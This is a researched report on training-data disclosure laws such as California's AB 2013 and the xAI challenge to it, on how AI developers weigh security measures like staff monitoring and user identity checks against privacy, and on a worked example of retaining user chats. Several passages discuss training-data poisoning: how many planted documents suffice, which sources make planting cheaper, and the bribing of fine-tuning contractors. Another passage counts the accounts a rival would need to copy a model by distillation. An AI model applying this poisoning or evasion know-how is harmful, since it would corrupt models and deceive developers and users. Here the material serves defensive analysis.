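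Three appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether to block the law for now. The rest of the case is on hold in the lower court, and developers must still publish their summaries.

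xAI has already published a short statement, which it says reveals no trade secrets. If that statement satisfies the law, the law has taken nothing from xAI. If it does not, AB 2013 demands more than California's lawyers suggest. The state could resolve much of the dispute by announcing how much detail it considers sufficient, though it would then have to decide whether a statement as general as OpenAI's is enough.

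xAI's property claim is stronger for its older models. Mondaq notes that AB 2013 covers systems released before it became law. Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before the governor signed it in September 2024, so xAI chose their data without knowing that it would have to describe it. For Grok-3 and later models, the company knew.

### The case for secrecy

Developers can argue that disclosure shows attackers where to plant data and shows rivals how to build a similar model, and that either harm outweighs the public's interest in disclosure.

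#### Planting data

An attacker who knows which sites a developer copies can poison its training data with less effort. Suppose a crawler takes one page in 20 from most sites but every page from a few. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to publish 5,000 pages on ordinary sites, but only 250 on a site copied in full. That is much less work, but software can write 5,000 pages in an afternoon.

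Attackers also know many of the likely sources already, since popular forums are obvious targets and many developers say they use Common Crawl. No provider had named its crawled sites by August, so the existing summaries add almost nothing to what attackers know. Disclosure is riskier for the small, carefully chosen datasets that developers use in fine-tuning, because if the contractor that writes them were named, an attacker would know whom to bribe or infiltrate. The leaked spreadsheet of approved and banned websites for contractors improving Claude was probably more useful to an attacker than anything in the required summaries.

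Disclosure can also help against poisoning. If a website's operators discover that hackers altered its pages for a week in March, they could warn the developers that used that month's crawl, but only if those developers had disclosed which crawl they used.

#### The recipe

xAI's argument about rivals is plausible for specific sources. Its motion gives the example of legal data, which most developers might take from court websites but some from less obvious places. A competitor that learned of such a source could copy it within days. PPC Land quotes xAI's complaint as saying that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire any important dataset it learned xAI was using.

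The argument is weaker for general descriptions. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that trade secrecy is easier to claim for details that let a competitor replicate a product than for abstract information. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, but not how. Cleaning methods are the kind of know-how that RAND's later report on securing algorithmic insights aims to protect. The EU's size bands reveal even less. The top band for text covers everything above 10 trillion tokens, and Maynard found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters all fell into it.

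Mondaq observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their California statements without apparent difficulty. This is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because OpenAI's statement doesn't name any datasets. Pleias's high grades are better evidence that a detailed summary is feasible, but Pleias has less to lose from disclosure than a company selling one of the world's best models.

#### The public's interest

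xAI argues that consumers care how well a model performs, not what it was trained on, so that only competitors would benefit from the summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and lists people who would use them, from parents to financial advisers. Judge Bernal gave the example of somebody checking whether a model had learned from certain medical data.

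xAI is probably right that few people will read a summary before opening a chatbot. But few people read drug trial reports either, and they still benefit when doctors and journalists do. The strongest interests belong to people who are not choosing a product at all, such as the writer whose book a developer copied or the patient whose letter it scraped. Performance tests tell them nothing.

Outside scrutiny has also exposed child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator (Whitmer and Rashkovich, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, 2026). Researchers found the material because they could inspect the dataset itself, so the case supports open datasets more than summaries. A summary would at least have told them which dataset to inspect. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an advocacy group that backs the law, adds that removing some data is probably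 the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it.

The balance therefore depends on how much detail a company publishes. OpenAI's statement is so general that it does the company almost no harm and the public little good. A full list of sources with their proportions would be far more useful to both the public and competitors.

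### Middle ways

#### Better categories

A developer could publish the share of its corpus that comes from each type of source, such as 8% from social media and 1% from health forums, without naming any sites. People could then see how much a model relies on personal writing, and regulators could compare developers. Exact percentages would reveal part of the developer's data mixture, so it might give ranges instead. It could also publish the names of the sites when it retires the model. By then the list would have lost much of its commercial value, but people whose data came from those sites would have waited years to learn that the developer had used it.

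#### Confidential disclosure

Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring developers, and the vendors that sell them data, to report on their datasets. A regulator could receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. The AI Act already partly does this, since most providers must keep technical documentation on how they obtained and selected their data, and give it to the AI Office on request.

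The regulator would then hold several companies' secrets, making it an attractive target. Government systems aren't always secure, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed. Regulators could reduce the risk by inspecting the details at the developer's offices and taking away only their conclusions. The Canadian inquiry came close to this when officials interviewed OpenAI's staff and published general findings about its data.

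Confidential disclosure can also settle individual disputes. In a 2025 case about automated credit checks, the EU Court of Justice held that a company citing trade secrets against an access request must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' rights. The same rule for training data would prevent a developer from deciding alone that its secrecy outweighs the brother's request, though he would still have to make a complaint and wait.

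#### Searching for one's own data

A search tool would serve individuals best. Website owners could prove they control a site by placing a file on it, then learn whether the corpus contains its pages and when a crawler took them. Their server logs may record visits from a developer's own crawler, but they don't show which datasets the developer bought or downloaded from others.

Searching for personal text is riskier. If the tool accepted short phrases, an employer could search for the brother's name with one disease after another until something matched. The tool could require a passage of, say, 50 consecutive words, which someone could copy from the letter but not guess. A match would still confirm to anyone with a copy of the letter that the developer had it, but this reveals much less than the letter itself.

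Rivals would also use the tool to learn about a developer's sources. Checking 20 pages from each of 1,000 websites would take only 20,000 searches and give them a fair picture. Limiting each verified person to 20 searches would make this much harder without affecting most honest users, but verifying people requires collecting more personal data.

The larger obstacle is the developers' resistance. In December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Developers have reason to resist, since a confirmed match could become evidence in a lawsuit. They could also fairly object that a search tool requires them to keep the corpus, or at least an index of it, long after training. A law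 that created such a tool would have to set a date for destroying the index, after which searches would return no answer.

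## How a developer weighs security measures against privacy

Many security measures collect personal data to protect other personal data. A search tool does this when it verifies its users. Access logs record what employees open, vetting produces files on employees' finances and families, and identity checks leave a company or its supplier with scans of passports. Data protection law applies to these records as it does to chats, so a security team has to justify collecting them before it starts.

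### The test a security measure must pass

Most security measures that use personal data rely on legitimate interest and must pass the same three-part test as scraping. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024), a draft for consultation, accept network and information security as such an interest, but the company has to state it precisely, for example as "stopping departing engineers from copying weights" rather than "protecting the company". A measure fails the necessity step if it is merely useful, or if a reasonable, less intrusive alternative would work as well. In the balancing test, the company must consider the unease and self-censorship that constant monitoring causes. Deleting data early or restricting access to it can tip the balance in the company's favour, but cannot justify an unnecessary measure.

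The EDPB adds that security does not justify excessive use of personal data, and cites the risk from tools that inspect the content of all network traffic. It also notes that information security covers matters outside the GDPR, such as trade secrets. A developer that guards its weights therefore has a lawful commercial interest, but it can't claim to be protecting people's data unless the weights contain personal data.

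A developer might prefer to rely on a legal obligation as its GDPR basis for monitoring people, because that basis involves no balancing test. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but it doesn't require companies to read their employees' email, so the developer would have to show that doing so was necessary to meet the obligation. California's SB 53 can't supply the obligation, because the GDPR requires it to come from EU or member state law.

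### Monitoring and vetting staff

In *Insider Risk Investigator*, an undated job advertisement, OpenAI asks for experience with user behaviour analytics, software that learns employees' habits and raises an alert when those habits change. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes another tool, relying on a report in The Information that cites one unnamed person. When a news story reveals something internal, OpenAI's security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read company documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool suggests which files or channels the information came from and who had access to them. It is unclear whether the tool has identified a leaker.

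A European company could pursue the same aim lawfully, but it would struggle to show that it needed to search everybody's messages. Suppose 40 of its 3,000 employees opened the leaked document. Searching those 40 people's messages first affects far fewer people and will often work as well. It will miss somebody who heard about the document without opening it, so the company might widen the search if the first one fails.

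A developer also has to consider employees who leak for good reasons. The public learned how OpenAI's contractors read ChatGPT conversations because someone gave documents to a reporter, and a tool like this might have identified that person. SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, and EU law protects many whistleblowers, but neither covers every conversation with a journalist.

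The level 4 measures listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues differ greatly in how much they reveal about staff. Some require employees to report relationships, follow social media rules and submit publications for review. Others collect much less information. In a canary trap, the company plants false information, such as a different detail in each team's copy of a document, and sees which one leaks. During compulsory holidays, a substitute takes over and may notice something the regular operator was hiding. In Europe, a developer should be able to explain why these less intrusive measures were not enough before it asks researchers about their relationships.

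#### European limits

Employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, so their consent is a weak legal basis for monitoring them. Article 88 of the GDPR lets each member state add its own rules on employees' personal data. The European Court of Human Rights set a general standard for workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The court ruled for the engineer because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew about the monitoring in advance or whether a less intrusive method was available.

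German employees can elect a works council, and employers need the council's agreement before introducing software capable of monitoring behaviour or performance. If the two cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. German employers may also use an employee's data to uncover a crime only if documented facts support a suspicion against that employee. French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the staff committee, but it has no veto. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in Munich, so a works council there could delay monitoring software already in use on staff in California.

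The AI Act classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. Behaviour analytics may fall into this group, in which case the Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply from December 2027.

American laws on workplace monitoring mostly require employers to give notice. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes how these laws vary by state. Maine's, enacted in 2026, requires employers to tell staff what they monitor and why, and to mention monitoring at job interviews. It also limits surveillance in the home. California goes further than most states. Its consumer privacy law, which has covered employees since 2023, requires data collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

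Regulators' best-known cases on staff monitoring concern productivity, but security monitoring collects similar data. Gelman and colleagues recount how CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in 2023 for using handheld scanners to monitor workers. A Barclays tool first gave managers anonymised data about time at desks and later showed them individuals. A security team's behaviour analytics could change in the same way, since software that detects an unusual download at 3 a.m. also records who starts work late. H&M's managers in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems, which came to light when somebody accidentally exposed them on a network drive, and the company was fined €35.3 million. Files that an employer collects about staff therefore also need protection from theft and from curious colleagues.

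More monitoring does not always catch more thieves, because too many alerts can hide the important ones, as Gelman and colleagues warn. They cite a figure from DTEX, which sells insider-threat software, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. Even if that figure is too high, it suggests concentrating checks on people who are leaving, which is cheaper and less intrusive than watching everyone closely.

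#### Background checks

The SL5 draft would have developers rescreen staff in its highest tier every 13 months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends updating background checks periodically or when an employee's access to sensitive information changes significantly. A check prompted by a change in access is easier to defend in Europe, because an employee who moves from marketing to the team that stores the weights poses a new risk. Article 10 of the GDPR allows private employers to use criminal records only where the law authorises it, so a criminal record check that is routine in San Francisco may be unlawful in Paris.

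Vetting also has limits. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. It suggests that developers report on their checks for high-risk roles and on any security violations, which would let outsiders judge the vetting without seeing anyone's file.

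### Identity checks on users

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires some users to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic may ask for this when users try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that this applies to a "small number of cases". Persona, the outside firm that runs the checks, also provides age verification for ChatGPT. OpenAI began asking organisations in April 2025 to verify themselves with a government ID before using some advanced models through the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

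Anthropic is the controller of the verification data and does not use it for training. Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them but does not give a deletion date on the page. This is a significant gap, because the documents and selfies have largely served their purpose once the check and any appeal are over.

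#### Access to the most capable models

A developer can justify checking the identity and employer of people who want access to a model for finding software vulnerabilities. Blocking dangerous requests is less intrusive, but it works less well, because a security consultant and a criminal may type the same question. The checks help the developer tell them apart. The same argument does not justify checking everyone who wants help with a recipe.

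The selfie needs further justification. Software that matches a face to a document processes biometric data, which Article 9 protects, so the developer will usually need explicit consent. Consent is freely given only if the user has a real alternative, such as a video call in which an employee checks the document without face-matching software. Lewis Silkin reports that the EU Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would add safeguards for biometric checks, but that position is not law.

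Anthropic also rejects digital IDs. This rule is questionable because EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these are designed to let people prove one fact without handing over a whole document. The wallets are new and few people have one, so Anthropic could reasonably wait before relying on them, but it should not need to forbid them.

#### Users suspected of copying a model

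Developers also want to identify customers who may be using distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's page does not list this as a reason for a check, but "platform integrity" could cover it.

A rival that wants three million answers within 30 days, and asks no more than 200 questions a day from each account to look ordinary, needs 500 accounts. Without identity checks, it can open them with 500 email addresses and some payment cards, but with checks it must find 500 people willing to show their documents and faces. At $40 each, this costs $20,000, which would do little to deter a company that spends millions on training.

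Checking every user's identity would therefore be hard to justify as a defence against copying. The developer could first look for accounts that share payment details or send related questions at the same time, and limit how many answers those accounts receive. It could then ask for identification only from accounts that still look suspicious. A customer flagged by mistake should be able to appeal, or keep using a slower service without providing identification.

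#### Breaches at identity-checking firms

In February 2026, security researchers found readable source code for Persona's web pages on a test site. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly 2,500 files were accessible. Persona's own account, *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), states that the files contained no customer data or passwords and that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about it. The incident showed careless configuration but, by Persona's account, harmed nobody whose identity the company had checked.

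A breach at IDScan, which checks IDs for entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops, was far worse. Nothing links the company to an AI developer, but it held the same kind of data. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026. IDScan's preliminary estimate was that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hackers were offering about 153 million licence scans for sale. IDScan has not explained how it reached its estimate or whether its logs can show the true number.

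People can change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth. Criminals can also use stolen licences to impersonate people in later identity checks, which makes those checks less reliable for everybody. Requiring a physical document and a live selfie, as Anthropic does, reduces the risk of impersonation, but only deleting the scans promptly reduces the risk of exposing details that people can't change.

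### Who decides

A developer's security chief decides which threats to prioritise, chooses tools and sets rules for logging. The chief answers to management, which can change the budget, reject the chief's advice or appoint a replacement.

The GDPR requires a data protection officer (DPO) at companies whose core business involves regular, systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive data. Under Article 38, DPOs report directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not tell them how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing them.

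A data protection officer (DPO) may have another job at the company only if it creates no conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that there may be a conflict if the other job involves deciding why and how personal data is used. A security chief who decides how long to keep chats for catching attackers cannot credibly check whether that period is lawful, and so should not also be the DPO.

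The company must seek the DPO's advice on an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that a planned use of data creates for people, but management can reject that advice. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it begins that use. The DPO is the regulator's contact at the company, so managers who ignore a written warning know the regulator may read it.

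Developers publish little about how they weigh security measures against privacy in practice. The GDPR requires companies to publish contact details for the data protection officer (DPO), but not the DPO's advice. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group makes recommendations on severe risks, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave comparable decisions to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Neither framework gives the DPO a role, and neither company appears to have published a rule for disagreements between the DPO and the security chief. By law, the company makes the decision and is responsible for it.

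Regulators can ask developers for documentation of their decisions. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) summarises what the Irish regulator learned from engaging with about 180 AI products and services. The regulator expects companies to document their choices and show how the data protection officer took part in the impact assessment. It complained of general statements of compliance without evidence.

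### Ten million conversations

The invented developer from the break-in example has its headquarters in San Francisco and a European office in Dublin. It expects personal account holders to have ten million conversations in January 2027. The product team wants to use these conversations for training, and the security team wants to use them to detect misuse. Business customers who keep their own logs under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or Private Safety Processing are not included.

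#### The data protection decision

The developer has to treat the two uses as separate purposes, settle a legal basis for each before January, and tell users about both. It chooses legitimate interest for both and applies the legitimate interest test to each use separately. The data protection officer advises on the impact assessments, and a senior executive signs them. The Irish regulator considers such assessments likely to be necessary for training any new model.

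Users have switched training off for 2.5 million of the conversations, leaving 7.5 million. The developer then finds that the switch did not work on some phones for two days, and removes another 300,000. This follows an Irish case, summarised by Legal 500, in which up to 7.7 million mobile users of a chatbot could not opt out and the company promised not to train on data collected during the fault. A classifier finds health details or other sensitive data in 900,000 more, and removing those leaves 6.3 million. A pilot shows that two million would improve the model almost as much as all 6.3 million, so the developer randomly selects two million, masks personal details and waits until 1 March for objections before training.

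The security team needs all ten million, because attackers would switch training off to avoid detection. It asks to keep the text for 90 days. The DPO asks for evidence, and the team's records show that nearly all past attacks were recognisable within two weeks. The executive approves keeping the text for 14 days, and only scores and fingerprints after that.

#### The security decision

The security chief asks who might steal or alter these copies. At five kilobytes each, ten million conversations take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so the developer bans removable media and gives staff no general search function. Outsiders could also plant chats to poison the model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 planted samples were enough to do this. Because the developer samples about a third of the eligible chats, an attacker would need to plant nearly 800 to get that many into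 the training set. To make this harder, the developer takes no more than five chats from any account, so the attacker would need at least 50 accounts.

| Copy | Approval | Who can open it | Main controls | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history, 10 million | Part of the service | The user | Encryption; no staff access by default | Within 30 days after the user deletes it |
| Misuse store, 10 million | Executive, after the DPO's advice | Scanning software | Separate key; no staff search | 14 days after each chat; the last on 14 February 2027 |
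| Flagged chats, about 20,000 | Covered by the same decision | Ten reviewers | One chat at a time; every view logged | When cleared, and by 28 February 2027 at the latest |
| Confirmed misuse, about 400 | Two reviewers | Two investigators | Two people to export | 31 January 2028 |
| Scores and fingerprints | Covered by the misuse decision | Scanning software | No text | 31 July 2027 |
| Training set, 2 million | Executive, after the DPO's advice | Six data engineers | Codes in place of account IDs; two people to export | 30 April 2027, when training ends |
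| Sealed training archive | Executive, after the DPO's advice | Investigators, with two approvals | Offline and encrypted; key to the codes stored separately | 31 December 2027 |
| Access logs | Executive, and a works council where there is one | Audit team | Staff cannot alter them | 12 months after each entry |

The reviewers receive about 650 flagged chats a day, so ten people who each read 100 a day can keep up. If they find a threat of violence, they can report it to the police. The EDPB accepts that a company may report individual threats it comes across, but a commercial company generally cannot justify systematically collecting data to pass to the police. The purpose of the misuse store must therefore be to protect the service.

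#### Where the answers collide

The hardest conflict is over sensitive data. The training team can leave out chats about illness, but the security team cannot, because attackers would then add a sentence about their health to every prompt to avoid review. The EDPB notes that a whole dataset counts as sensitive if it contains one sensitive item and the company could not separate the sensitive items from the rest when it collected them. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9, and none of those exceptions clearly fits.

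The developer can reduce the harm by encrypting chats that appear to be about health with a second key. The scanning software could use this key, but reviewers could use it only after an account had triggered several alerts. The storage would still not be clearly lawful, so the developer should consult the regulator under Article 36 before January. The consultation can take up to 14 weeks, so it has to start by late September. If the developer starts collecting without an answer, the executive is accepting a legal risk on behalf of people who know nothing about it.

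The two teams also disagree about account IDs. Removing them protects users, but if somebody poisons the training set, investigators will want to know which accounts the planted chats came from. The developer replaces the IDs with codes and lets investigators see the key that links them to accounts only when tampering is suspected.

On 20 February, the security team learns of a new attack technique. The team's own store no longer holds the text of the January chats, but the training set still contains two million of them. Searching them for attackers would use them for a new purpose. The executive lets software count how many chats used the technique but refuses to release the key, so the team learns how common the attack was but not who used it. If the technique could help somebody build a biological weapon, the executive might reasonably release the key, after a new assessment and with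 the DPO's advice on file.

The access logs protect the people in the chats from the reviewers. A log can show that a reviewer opened a conversation they weren't assigned. Intruders spent five months inside IDScan's systems, which suggests that 90 days of logs would be too short. But the logs also record how fast each reviewer works and when they take breaks. If the developer moves the reviewers to Munich and they elect a works council, the developer will need the council's agreement to use the logs. The council might accept 12 months of storage on condition that managers never use the logs to assess performance. The developer should offer that condition wherever its reviewers work.
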